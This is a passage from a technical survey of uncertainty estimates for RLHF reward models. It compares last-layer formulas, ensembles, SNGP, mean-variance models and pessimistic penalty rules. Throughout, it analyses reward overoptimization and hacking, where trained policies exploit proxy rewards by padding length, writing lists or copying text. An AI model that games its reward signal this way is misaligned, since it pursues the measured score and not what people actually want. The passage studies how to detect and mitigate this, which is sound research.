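The fall in squared error also exaggerates how well the estimates identify reliable predictions. On UltraFeedback, selecting responses with the deep ensemble instead of at random cut the error by 68 percent, but the share of variance in the ratings that the predictions left unexplained fell only from 43.7 to 36.8 percent. Dividing the squared error by that share gives the variance of the ratings, which fell from about 3.4 to 1.3. Most of the improvement therefore came from selecting responses with similar ratings, which are easier to predict.

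The test also measures errors against individual ratings, which contain aleatoric noise. UARM's intervals include this noise because they cover the range of plausible ratings, while ensemble disagreement is meant to measure only epistemic uncertainty. A method can do well on this test by avoiding responses that people rate inconsistently, even if the model's average reward for those responses is correct. UARM's lead over deep ensembles may therefore be smaller when the aim is to find wrong rewards.

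Gleave and Irving came closer to measuring errors in the reward itself, because they used another model's probabilities as the truth instead of individual labels. Their largest ensemble had a rank correlation of 0.36 between variance and error. If the ranks follow the pattern of a bivariate normal distribution, then for two randomly chosen comparisons between summaries, the one with the higher variance has the larger error about 62 percent of the time.

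Even a perfect uncertainty estimate would often fail this test. It would give the correct spread of possible errors for each response, but the actual error is a single draw from that spread. If errors are normally distributed and one response's standard deviation is twice another's, its error will be larger only 70 percent of the time, or 80 percent if its standard deviation is three times the other's. A correlation of 0.36 is therefore less discouraging than it looks, but still a weak basis for decisions about individual responses. The experiment does not show whether a last-layer estimate would have done better on the same summaries.

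### Following a policy through training

Zhang and colleagues tested their last-layer estimate on a policy in training, treating the scores of a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model as the true rewards. The proxy reward model and the policy were LLaMA models with 7 billion parameters each. They ran the experiment on two datasets, Anthropic HH, which contains conversations with an assistant, and TL;DR, which contains summaries of Reddit posts. They drew preference labels from the Bradley-Terry probabilities implied by the gold scores, then flipped the labels on a random 30 percent of the pairs.

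They trained the policy with PPO for 1,500 steps and left out the KL penalty to provoke severe overoptimization. Every 10 steps, they recorded the proxy reward, the gold reward and the uncertainty of the policy's responses. They estimated uncertainty from last-layer embeddings, from an ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter reward models and from an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models. The smaller ensemble has about 9 billion parameters in total, roughly comparable to the single 7-billion-parameter model used for the last-layer estimate.

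On both datasets, the last-layer uncertainty rose as the gap between the proxy and gold rewards widened. The 3-billion-parameter ensemble's uncertainty followed the gap less closely, especially on TL;DR, where it did not rise steadily with the gap. Using five small models instead of three did not fix this. The 7-billion-parameter ensemble needs far more memory and compute, so Zhang and colleagues included it for completeness and claim an advantage only over ensembles of comparable total size.

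The result therefore suggests that one larger model with the last-layer formula can be a better use of memory than three small models, but it does not show that the formula is better than disagreement between equally capable models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 3-billion-parameter models failed because they had not learned the preferences well enough.

The policy also learned to exploit a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and the smaller models may not share its errors. If all three small models correctly gave a bad response a low score, their variance would be low where the larger model was most wrong. The difference between the ensemble's mean and the larger model's score would then indicate the error, but the ensemble's variance would not.

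On Anthropic HH, the Gaussian process variant followed the gap about as well as the linear last-layer formula. Zhang and colleagues treat the early rise in its uncertainty on TL;DR, between steps 100 and 500, as a weakness, but high uncertainty does not imply that an error has already occurred. The policy may have moved to unfamiliar responses that the reward model happened to score correctly. More runs with different random seeds could show whether the reward model often scores such responses incorrectly.

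### Does the estimate pick out the bad responses?

A correlation over the course of training between an uncertainty estimate and the gap between proxy and gold reward is weaker evidence than it seems. As training moves the policy away from its starting point, its responses become less familiar and the gap widens. The uncertainty estimate can rise for the same reason without identifying which of the current responses the reward model overrates.

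In this invented example, a policy produces two responses at each of three checkpoints:

| Training step | Response | Uncertainty | Proxy minus gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | A | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 500 | B | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | C | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | D | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,500 | E | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,500 | F | 3.2 | 2.8 |

The average uncertainty is 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1 at the three checkpoints, and the average error is 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0, so the averages are perfectly correlated. Across the six individual responses, the correlation is 0.94. But at every checkpoint, the response with the higher uncertainty has the smaller error, so subtracting the uncertainty from the proxy reward would favour the more overrated response.

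Policy training depends on how responses compare with each other, so subtracting the same amount from every reward at a given step would not change which responses the policy learns to prefer. To work as a penalty, an uncertainty estimate must be higher for overrated responses than for the others the policy currently produces. An estimate whose average rises during training, but which doesn't distinguish the overrated responses, could still help developers decide when to stop. The number of training steps or the KL divergence might do that equally well.

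Zhang and colleagues' experiment is still a meaningful test, since the 3-billion-parameter ensemble did poorly on TL;DR even though its uncertainty could also have risen with training. But their analysis does not measure how well any of the estimates sorts responses from the same training step. Policies trained with an uncertainty penalty provide indirect evidence on this, which a later section examines.

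### Evidence from robotics

*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) compares uncertainty estimates for neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. It provides only indirect evidence about reward models, but it includes several comparisons that reward model experiments lack.

The networks use flow matching, which starts from random numbers and changes them in small steps until they form an action. At each step, the network predicts a velocity, which is the direction and speed of the change. Römer and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained policy twice on the same data in different random orders. They then measured how much the two copies' velocities differed across the steps, giving more weight to later ones, and called this measure velocity-field disagreement (VFD).

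VFD was tested on ten simulated household tasks to see whether tasks with higher uncertainty had lower success rates. The sign of the rank correlation is reversed, so 1 means success always falls as uncertainty rises. The correlations for three policies were 0.71, 0.53 and 0.44 with VFD, and 0.50, 0.33 and −0.12 with the distance between finished actions.

Part of the reason may be that finished actions can differ even when no knowledge is missing. If a robot can grasp a bowl from either side, two copies that have both learned this can still produce different actions by chance. VFD avoids much of this by comparing the velocities that the two copies predict from the same intermediate point. Whether an ensemble's disagreement is informative can therefore depend on which outputs are compared. Comparing reward model scores that have different zero points would be a similar mistake.

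The best competing measure had a correlation 0.05 to 0.17 below VFD's. The inventors of that competing measure developed it with a last-layer Laplace approximation, but Römer and colleagues applied it to samples from their ensemble. The result therefore compares two ways of measuring disagreement, and doesn't compare ensembles to last-layer methods.

Their experiments on choosing new training data do include a last-layer method. They let each method choose which human demonstrations to collect and averaged the policy's success rate over the rounds of training. With the SmolVLA policy, the average was 52.3 percent for VFD, 45.6 percent for a method based on last-layer gradients and 44.6 percent for random choice. With FastWAM, a larger policy, the averages were 61.1, 55.6 and 54.2 percent. But the last-layer method also used a different rule for choosing demonstrations, so the uncertainty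 estimate may not account for the whole difference.

The comparison closest to coverage against disagreement concerns detecting failures while a robot operates. Römer and colleagues tested two methods that raise an alarm when the robot's observations look unlike its training data. A coverage matrix also measures unfamiliarity, but differently. VFD had a balanced accuracy of 72 percent, compared with 64 percent for the better of the two unfamiliarity methods. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures a method catches and the share of successes it does not flag.

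The difference came from false alarms. VFD raised no alarm in 81 percent of successful attempts, compared with 58 and 54 percent for the unfamiliarity methods. If these rates are averages over the same tests as the balanced accuracy, VFD caught about 63 percent of failures and the better unfamiliarity method about 70 percent. The unfamiliarity method was therefore at least as good at detecting failures, but it often raised an alarm in new situations that the robot could handle. A coverage matrix could similarly assign high uncertainty to a response that is unlike the training data but that the reward model scores correctly.

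A second trained model may not always be necessary. In real-world failure detection, Römer and colleagues replaced it with a copy of the first model with random noise added to its weights. With the settings that required the least computation, balanced accuracy fell only from 70 to 68 percent. Using four trained models and more computation raised it to 78 percent.

### Why the results can differ

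An ensemble's variance can reflect errors anywhere in the network, whereas the last-layer formula reflects only uncertainty about the head. However, the ensemble's variance is subject to sampling noise, which the formula avoids. Suppose the reward's error variance is 4 for one response and 1 for another. If the members' scores are independent and normally distributed with these variances, an ensemble of three will correctly give the first response the higher variance 80 percent of the time, and an ensemble of five will do so 90 percent of the time.

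If the difference in variance comes entirely from the head's weights, the last-layer formula can rank the responses correctly every time. But if the backbone represents the first response badly, the formula may give both responses the same uncertainty. Even a noisy ensemble would then do better, as long as its members make different mistakes. The better estimate therefore depends on where the reward model's errors come from, which varies with the backbone, the training data and the responses.

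This could explain part of the linear head's success in *RewardUQ*. For a given starting model, every method begins with the same pretrained network, so the ensembles have little chance to detect errors in its representation. Their variance estimates still have sampling noise because the ensembles are finite, with a relative error of about 32 percent for 20 heads and 53 percent for 8 adapters.

The quality of the small reward models is a more plausible cause of the ensemble's failure on TL;DR than sampling noise. Zhang and colleagues looked at uncertainty over many responses, which averages out much of the noise, and increasing the ensemble from three to five members did not help. A fair comparison would therefore need ensemble members the same size as the model that supplies the embeddings.

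A comparison of the two estimates would also need a consistent way to measure the error. The zero points of the gold and proxy rewards can differ for every prompt, so the gap between the rewards for a single response means little until researchers compare it with the gap for another response to the same prompt. The scales may differ too. If 30 percent of the labels are flipped at random, a response with a gold reward 1 point higher than another's has a 59 percent chance of being labeled as preferred, down from 73 percent. A proxy that learned these probabilities perfectly would score the two responses only about 0.37 apart. Without rescaling, some of the measured error would come from the flipped labels' effect on the scale, even if the proxy ranked every response correctly.

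Researchers could test this directly by training several reward models of the same size, using one to train a policy, and computing both uncertainty estimates for the policy's responses. They could then check which estimate better predicts the error in that reward model's reward differences between responses to the same prompt at the same training step. Including response length and a constant uncertainty as baselines would show whether either estimate adds anything to what developers can already measure.

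## Which errors does each method fail to see?

An uncertainty estimate can be low for a response that the reward model scores incorrectly. Last-layer estimates miss errors that arise in the backbone, ensembles miss errors that all their members make, and both miss errors that come from the labels.

### When the backbone merges different responses

In the earlier two-dimensional example, a response with embedding (2, 0) had a reward of 1.0 and an uncertainty of 0.2. Both numbers depend only on the embedding. If the policy starts citing invented court rulings, which no training response did, and the backbone also maps these answers to (2, 0), they get the same reward and the same low uncertainty as sound answers with that embedding.

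If the backbone stays frozen, collecting labels doesn't help. Suppose people compare 100 sound answers with 100 answers that cite invented rulings, and always choose the sound one. The two embeddings in each pair are identical, so the model predicts a preference probability of 0.5 whatever the head's weights are, and the head learns nothing. The difference matrix H doesn't change, because every difference is zero. But each of the 200 embeddings adds 4 to the top-left entry of M, raising it from 100 to 900, so the uncertainty computed from M falls from 0.2 to 0.07.

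The two kinds of answer do not need to have identical embeddings. If invented rulings moved the embedding slightly, to (2, 0.1), the uncertainty under the original M would increase only from 0.2 to 0.206.

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes feature collapse, in which a network maps inputs unlike its training data to the same features as training inputs. In the paper's example, the training data form two clusters of points in a plane. An ordinary network squeezed the plane almost into a line and mapped a point from an unrelated area onto one of the clusters.

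Their explanation concerns networks trained together with a Gaussian process output layer. The training objective includes a penalty that grows with the determinant of K + σ²I, where K holds the similarities between training embeddings and σ² is the noise variance. For two embeddings with similarity k and a noise variance of 0.1, the determinant is 1.1² − k². It falls from 1.21 when the embeddings are unrelated (k = 0) to 0.21 when they are identical (k = 1), so the network can lower the penalty by making embeddings more alike.

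The Bradley-Terry loss has no such penalty, but it also gives the backbone no reason to keep distinctions that don't help predict people's choices. For example, if every ruling in the training responses was real, a feature that detected invented rulings would not have improved any prediction. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* that unconstrained networks discard such information.

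Good accuracy on familiar data can hide the collapse. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and it classified 93.6 percent of test images correctly. But it gave a photograph of a house number a higher uncertainty than a CIFAR-10 image only 49.8 percent of the time, no better than chance. A network constrained to preserve distances reached 95.9 percent on the same comparison. The two networks also had different architectures, so the constraint may not explain the whole improvement.

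### Keeping distinct inputs apart

The constraint came from earlier work, including the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) of Liu, Lin and colleagues. SNGP changes both the hidden layers and the output layer.

Spectral normalization limits how far each weight matrix can stretch a vector. After every training step, the algorithm estimates the matrix's largest stretching factor and scales the matrix down if the factor exceeds a chosen limit. This works together with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so that h(x) = x + g(x). If g changes by at most α times the change in its input, then

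(1 − α) ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α) ‖x − x′‖

With α below 1, the layer cannot map two different inputs to the same point. But each layer can still shrink the distance between them, and these reductions multiply. After 12 layers with α = 0.5, two inputs could be as little as 1/4,096 of their original distance apart, so the guarantee still allows them to end up almost at the same point.

The output layer approximates a Gaussian process. It turns the embedding into 1,024 random cosine features, Φ, and computes the variance

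Φᵀ (I + Σ p(1 − p) ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹ Φ

This is the Bayesian last-layer formula applied to Φ instead of e, with single inputs in place of pairs. The cosine features make the variance depend on distance from the training data as well as direction. However, van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that with a fixed number of features, the uncertainty shrinks everywhere as data accumulate. On a toy problem, SNGP's uncertainty in a region without data was very high after training on 1,000 points, but after a million points it was as low there as near the data.

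Liu, Lin and colleagues tested SNGP on BERT, a small language model, which had to assign users' requests to 150 services and recognize requests that fitted none of them. An unfamiliar request got a higher uncertainty than a familiar one 89.7 percent of the time with ordinary BERT, 94.1 percent with the Gaussian process layer alone and 96.9 percent with full SNGP, so both changes helped. SNGP took 17.4 milliseconds per request, compared with 10.4 for ordinary BERT and 84.5 for an ensemble of ten.

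The larger drawback for a developer is that spectral normalization has to shape the hidden layers during training, so a finished reward model would need retraining. The coverage matrix works with any finished reward model that has a linear head. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a later paper on SNGP, presents the method as suitable for transformers, the architecture of most language models. But the original proof treats g as a weight matrix followed by a simple nonlinear function. Attention layers multiply activations by one another, so limiting their weights is not enough to prove the inequality.

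SNGP is also better suited to recognizing an unfamiliar kind of response than a small but decisive error in a familiar one, because preserving distances between responses doesn't make those distances a good measure of quality. A correct proof and a copy with one wrong sign are nearly identical as text, so a network that preserves distance will tend to keep them close together.

### Is the reward head the main source of error?

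Zhang and colleagues claim that the reward head is the weak part, based mainly on studies of spurious correlations, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection to it.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used the Waterbirds dataset, in which 95 percent of waterbird training images have water in the background and 95 percent of landbird training images have land. Networks trained on it rely heavily on the background. The researchers kept the trained network but replaced its last layer with a new one, fitted to a small dataset in which each type of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird type and background that the network classifies least accurately.

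| Dataset | Misleading feature | Worst group before | Worst group after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | Mentions of social groups | 55.6% | 70.1% |

The networks must already have represented the relevant features, because changing only the last layer improved the predictions. In another test, every waterbird in the training data was on water and every landbird on land. The network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4 percent on ordinary images but 94 percent when a plain grey background replaced the scenery.

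If the embedding represents the relevant and misleading features separately, a coverage matrix can assign more uncertainty to inputs where the two disagree. Suppose one coordinate represents the bird and the other the background, each with a value of 1 or −1, and the values match in 95 of 100 training embeddings. With λ = 1 and b = 1, a matching image gets an uncertainty of 0.10 and a mismatched one 0.43. The formula does not identify which feature is relevant.

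The evidence is weaker for text, the medium that matters for reward models. On the two text datasets, the models still misclassified over a quarter of the worst group after retraining. The representation may be responsible, or the balanced dataset may have been too small to find the right weights. Retraining also requires knowing the misleading feature and collecting examples in which it fails. For a reward model that favours length, these would be comparisons in which the shorter answer is often better.

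Kirichenko and colleagues also found a limit to what the last layer can recover. They trained small networks on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. Retraining the last layer could not reliably recover the harder distinction between cars and trucks when the digit predicted the label perfectly, but it could when the digit was right only 95 or 99 percent of the time. Length is rarely a perfect guide to human preferences, so reward models are probably closer to the second case.

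*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied last-layer retraining to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases, but none of the malignant ones, had a coloured patch stuck to the skin. For lesions without a patch, retraining raised accuracy on malignant cases from 64 to 86 percent but lowered it on benign cases from 94 to 78 percent.

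Le and colleagues then examined individual coordinates of the embedding. Some responded only to the patch and some only to the lesion, and a new last layer could drop the first kind and keep the second. Others responded to the lesion when there was no patch but to the patch when there was one. Reweighting one of these mixed coordinates cannot separate the two responses. They caution that the result may not extend to other datasets and that the maps they used to interpret the coordinates may be inaccurate.

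Zhang and colleagues also cite experiments in which a language model trained on a weaker model's noisy labels classified well once its last layer was fitted to correct labels. Like the Waterbirds results, these experiments show that an embedding can retain useful information, but not that most of a reward model's remaining errors come from the head.

Two results described earlier count against the claim. In *RewardUQ*, heads on a frozen general-purpose backbone did worse than methods that adapted it, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that the pretraining seed affected scores more than the fine-tuning seed. If pretrained representations were interchangeable, the pretraining seed would have mattered much less. Eisenstein and colleagues observe that last-layer estimates account for the limited sample of preferences but not for this variation in the representation.

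### Ensembles whose members share a flaw

An ensemble can include that variation if its members come from separate pretraining runs. Eisenstein and colleagues found that this made best-of-n selection more reliable, and the benefit was larger in reinforcement learning, which moves the policy further from its starting point. They trained dialogue policies with progressively weaker KL penalties and scored the results with a larger reward model. These are the average scores for policies trained against reward models with 220 million parameters, using the mean of five models for each ensemble:

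| Weight of the KL penalty | Single reward model | Ensemble, same pretraining | Ensemble, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Varying the pretraining prevented most of the collapse at the weakest penalty, but the score still fell from 1.75 to 1.22. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, both ensembles were still improving at a penalty of 0.01, while the single model had begun to decline.

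Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for flaws that remained even when the reward models had different pretraining. They trained some policies against an ensemble of 770-million-parameter models and others against its individual members, and compared the policies' outputs with the preference data.

In dialogue, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50 percent for the ensemble and for three of its members. The other members' policies did not reach 50 percent, but averaging did not remove the flaw. Only about 8 percent of the answers in the preference data were lists, with about the same share among preferred and rejected answers. The labels therefore gave no obvious reason to favour lists, though lists may have shared other features with good answers.

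Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length under the ensemble, as did the longest string of characters they shared with the original post. In the preference data, people had only slightly favoured longer summaries and those that copied more. A third set of reward models learned from labels for factual accuracy, and each led its policy to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers. A summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that all the models learned this simple strategy, which would explain why ensembles helped little on that task and why varying the pretraining made hardly any difference.

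The members' disagreement may not reveal such a flaw, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose true quality rises by 0.01 per word up to 200 words and then levels off, and all the training responses have between 100 and 200 words. Five reward models learn slopes of 0.009, 0.0095, 0.010, 0.0105 and 0.011. Their scores for a 1,000-word answer are 7.2 to 8.8 points higher than for a 200-word answer, although the true difference is zero. The average error is 8.0, but the standard deviation is only 0.63, so a developer would have to subtract nearly 13 standard deviations to cancel the error.

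Eisenstein and colleagues similarly explain that ensembles can give good estimates near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, where the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong way. They recommend methods that explicitly represent distance from the preference data.

A last-layer estimate does this only partly. If length is a single coordinate of the embedding, the formula assumes that the linear trend continues, just as the five models do, and the estimated uncertainty grows no faster than the reward. If very long answers also have unusual values in other coordinates, the estimate can rise even when all five models predict similar rewards, though whether it rises enough depends on the backbone.

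Work from 2025 gives more reasons to expect correlated errors, though less directly than these experiments. Banerjee and colleagues proved that a variance-weighted penalty makes a policy less likely to end up worse than its starting point. The proof assumes that each learned reward equals the true reward plus noise that averages zero and is independent between responses. A shared bias towards length violates both assumptions because it raises the scores of all long answers together.

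*UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on reward models built from several specialized subnetworks, warns that a single reward model can inherit systematic biases. It also cites evidence favouring LoRA ensembles over linear heads on a shared backbone. This evidence is consistent with the idea that adapting the backbone makes errors less alike, though the gap reported earlier was small.

### When the labels are wrong in a consistent way

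Separate pretraining, a better backbone and more comparisons do not correct systematic bias in the labels. If labellers consistently favour longer answers for no good reason, a reward model that learns to predict their choices will favour them too.

Suppose that each pair of answers differs only by one unit of length, that the two answers are equally good, and that labellers choose the longer one 70 percent of the time. The true reward for the extra length is zero. With λ = 1, the Bayesian last-layer formula gives:

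| Comparisons | Learned reward for one unit of length | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.85 | 0.002 |

The learned reward settles at log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, while the uncertainty approaches zero. With only 100 comparisons, the true value is already almost four standard deviations from the learned one. Reward models trained separately on these data would also converge on 0.85, so the variance of an ensemble would approach zero too. Both estimates correctly measure how precisely the data determine the labellers' tendency.

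Zhang and colleagues flipped 30 percent of the labels at random. Random mistakes shrink the reward differences without changing their signs, so this experiment does not test systematic bias. Experiments with a gold reward model cannot easily test it either, because the model that supplies the labels also serves as the ground truth.

Some results from Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that errors learned from shared preference data matter in practice. They first evaluated their policies with a larger reward model, then with PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the preference data. With PaLM 2, they found more reward hacking in the policies trained by reinforcement learning, and win rates fell as the policies moved away from their starting point. The larger reward model probably shared some of the smaller reward models' errors. PaLM 2 may have had its own biases, so the comparison does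 not show how large the shared error was.

Developers need information from outside the training labels to detect a consistent bias. They could have experts judge a sample, or ask for comparisons between answers of equal length. Either check can reveal an error for which both methods estimate almost no uncertainty.

### When annotators disagree with each other

Annotators may also disagree because they want different things. If half prefer blunt advice and half prefer tactful advice, a reward model can learn the even split precisely, and its epistemic uncertainty should then be low. The last-layer formula is consistent with this, because an even split does not raise the uncertainty under either M or H.

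Mean-variance reward models, which treat each reward as a random draw from a normal distribution, are designed to represent this division. They output a mean μ and a variance s² for each response, and the variance describes aleatoric uncertainty. A common approximation to the resulting preference probability is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) ≈ σ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(1 + π(s₁² + s₂²)/8) )

If the means differ by 2, the probability is 0.88 when both variances are zero and 0.73 when they add up to 8. Training can therefore raise the variance where people's choices are less consistent than the means alone imply.

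A single pair cannot determine both the means and the variances. A difference of about 0.98 with no variance also gives a probability of 0.73, so the same votes could reflect an answer that is slightly better for everyone or much better for some people. The model has to use other comparisons that involve similar responses to tell these cases apart. Because the variance is also a learned output, it can be as wrong as the mean on an unfamiliar response, and a low value doesn't show that the model has relevant data.

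An ensemble of mean-variance models, as in the method of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, can estimate both disagreement among annotators and uncertainty from a lack of data. That method adds the two variances, which would be a mistake when looking for responses that need more labels, because more labels will not settle a question on which annotators are evenly divided.

### Judges that write a verdict

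Generative judges are language models that write an assessment and end it with a verdict or rating. They have no linear reward head, so the last-layer formula does not apply directly. A judge that is only prompted also has no training comparisons from which to build a coverage matrix.

The formula could be adapted to the judge's final choice between the tokens "A" and "B", because the difference between their log-probabilities is usually a linear function of the final embedding. But that embedding reflects the whole assessment the judge has just written. If the assessment contains a false claim, the verdict may follow from it with little apparent uncertainty.

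Repeated sampling needs no access to the embeddings. Eisenstein and colleagues asked PaLM 2 to compare two responses eight times in each order and took the majority verdict to get a more reliable evaluation. The split among the 16 verdicts could also serve as an uncertainty estimate. If a judge chose response A all eight times when A came first but only four times when it came second, the difference would suggest a bias towards the first position.

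However, samples from one judge all come from the same weights, so a judge that always favours the longer answer may return 16 identical verdicts. Several judges with different pretraining are closer to a reward ensemble and can expose some biases of individual judges, but not those they all share.

Another option is to prompt a judge model for an uncertainty estimate. Banerjee and colleagues prompted Gemini and DeepSeek models to represent a diverse population and give each text a range of scores between 1 and 100, wider if people were likely to disagree. They treated the reward as uniformly distributed over the range, so a range from 40 to 70 has a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 8.7. The standard deviation estimates how much people disagree, not how likely the judge is to be wrong. The experiment also defined the true reward as the midpoint of the judge's range, so it could not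 detect bias in the midpoint.

The table compares how the main estimates respond to each source of error. "Misleading features" means the backbone merges or mixes the distinctions that matter.

| Source of error | Last-layer estimate | Reward ensemble | Mean-variance model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin data | Rises if the embedding lies in a poorly covered direction | Usually rises, with sampling noise | No reliable response |
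| Misleading features | Can stay low | Rises if members represent the response differently | No reliable response |
| Shared shortcut | Rises only if the response also has unfamiliar features | Stays low where members agree | No reliable response |
| Biased labels | Falls towards zero as data grow | Falls towards zero as data grow | Learns the bias as a real preference |
| Divided annotators | Falls as data grow, even if votes stay split | Falls as data grow, even if votes stay split | Can stay high, as intended |

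## Does penalizing uncertain rewards produce a better policy, and does the estimator matter?

Developers can use an uncertainty estimate to lower the rewards it identifies as unreliable, a strategy called pessimism. Pessimism cannot correct errors that the estimate misses, and it can steer a policy away from good but unfamiliar responses. Experiments suggest that pessimism often helps, but most of them also changed the reward model or the training objective, so the gains cannot be attributed to the estimate alone.

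### Rules for turning an estimate into a reward

Coste and colleagues compare three rules for combining the scores of an ensemble's members. The simplest takes the mean. Worst-case optimization takes the lowest score, which protects the policy as long as at least one member does not overrate the response. Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a multiple λ of the variance from the mean. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which proposes a rival method, uses the last two rules as its ensemble baselines. It warns that taking the minimum can hurt performance because it is so conservative.

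Last-layer methods don't produce a set of scores from which to take a minimum, so they usually subtract a multiple of the standard deviation, which gives a lower confidence bound. The two rules can disagree, as they do in the earlier ensemble example, where three models scored response A at 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, and response B at 2.5, 0.4 and 1.9.

| Rule | Response A | Response B | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
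| Mean | 1.00 | 1.60 | B |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.40 | A |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 1.00 | 1.02 | B |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.90 | 0.52 | A |

Subtracting the variance has little effect when the models nearly agree and a large effect when they disagree strongly. The effect also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every score doubles the mean and the standard deviation but quadruples the variance, so the developer would have to halve λ to keep the same ranking.

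### One expression behind the ensemble rules

Hahami and colleagues showed in June 2026 that all three ensemble rules are limits or approximations of a single expression. They treat the reward of a response as a random quantity with distribution p. An imaginary adversary may replace p with another distribution Q to make the average reward lower, but pays a price of β times the KL divergence between Q and p. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

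r̃ = min over Q of [average of r under Q + β KL(Q ‖ p)] = −β log( average of e^(−r/β) under p )

When β is very large, the adversary cannot afford to change anything, and r̃ is the mean. As β approaches zero, changes become free, and r̃ approaches the lowest possible reward. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the expression becomes exactly

r̃ = μ − σ² / (2β)

which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). For the example, the next table compares the exact expression, with each of the three scores equally likely, to the normal approximation.

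| β | Response A, exact | Response B, exact | Response B, normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.56 | 1.54 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.51 | −4.25 |

In the last row, the approximation falls far below 0.4, the lowest score any model gave. Hahami and colleagues point out this weakness but still recommend the approximation for small ensembles, because it is hard to estimate much more than a distribution's mean and variance from a few scores.

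The lower confidence bound is not in this family because it subtracts bσ, whereas the expression for normal rewards subtracts σ²/(2β). The two penalties are equal only when σ = 2βb, and the variance penalty is larger when σ is above that value.

The derivation does not show that developers should be pessimistic, because uncertainty lowers the reward only if they choose to guard against the reward model being wrong in the harmful direction. Hahami and colleagues also work out the case without an adversary, where a standard Bayesian formulation averages over the possible rewards. The sign of the correction then reverses, and the effective reward is μ + σ²/(2β).

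### Why calibration matters more with a fixed coefficient

In Hahami and colleagues' formula, β is also the weight of the KL penalty. Developers have to choose that weight anyway, so it would set the size of the uncertainty penalty without further tuning. But no free multiplier would remain to correct a variance on the wrong scale. If five reward models share most of their error and their variance is only a fifth of the true value, the penalty will be a fifth of the intended size. A developer who tunes λ could compensate by making it five times larger. Hahami and colleagues suspect that tuning λ has been compensating for such errors in practice, and say that calibration becomes essential once theory sets the coefficient.

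The coefficients that work in experiments are far from the theoretical value. Coste and colleagues trained policies with a KL weight of 0.01, for which the formula gives λ = 50, but they used λ = 0.5. Shared errors cannot explain this gap, because they make the variance too small and would require a larger λ. The gap more likely arises because the formula uses the same weight, β, to limit both the policy and the adversary. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that these roles are distinct and that they equate the two weights for simplicity. With a separate weight of 1 for the adversary, the formula would give λ = 0.5.

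Too large a penalty can keep the policy from learning. In PPO experiments, *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) reports that a penalty weight of 10 reduced reward hacking, while a weight of 50 kept the policy from exploring and learning a stable strategy. These weights apply to a different uncertainty measure from ensemble variance, so developers cannot reuse them for an ensemble.

### How much pessimism added to averaging

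Coste and colleagues provide the main early evidence on ensemble penalties. Their policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and they built ensembles of five reward models with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters each. They trained each reward model on responses to 46,000 prompts, using the gold model's labels either unchanged or with 25 percent flipped. They then either selected the best of up to 12,500 responses or trained the policy with PPO for 3,000 steps.

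With the 44-million-parameter models, using an ensemble to select responses raised the final gold score above that of the average single reward model, by up to 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. These percentages depend on the gold score's arbitrary zero point, so win rates are easier to interpret. The table shows how often each rule's result got a higher gold score than a single reward model's result when the labels were noisy.

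| Rule | Best-of-n, 7M | Best-of-n, 44M | Best-of-n, 1.3B | PPO, 7M | PPO, 44M | PPO, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 57.7% | 57.8% | 72.3% | 50.8% | 60.2% | 56.2% |
| Minimum | 58.8% | 58.3% | 71.2% | 57.9% | 62.2% | 62.9% |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 61.3% | 58.2% | 73.8% | 59.0% | 63.0% | 63.1% |

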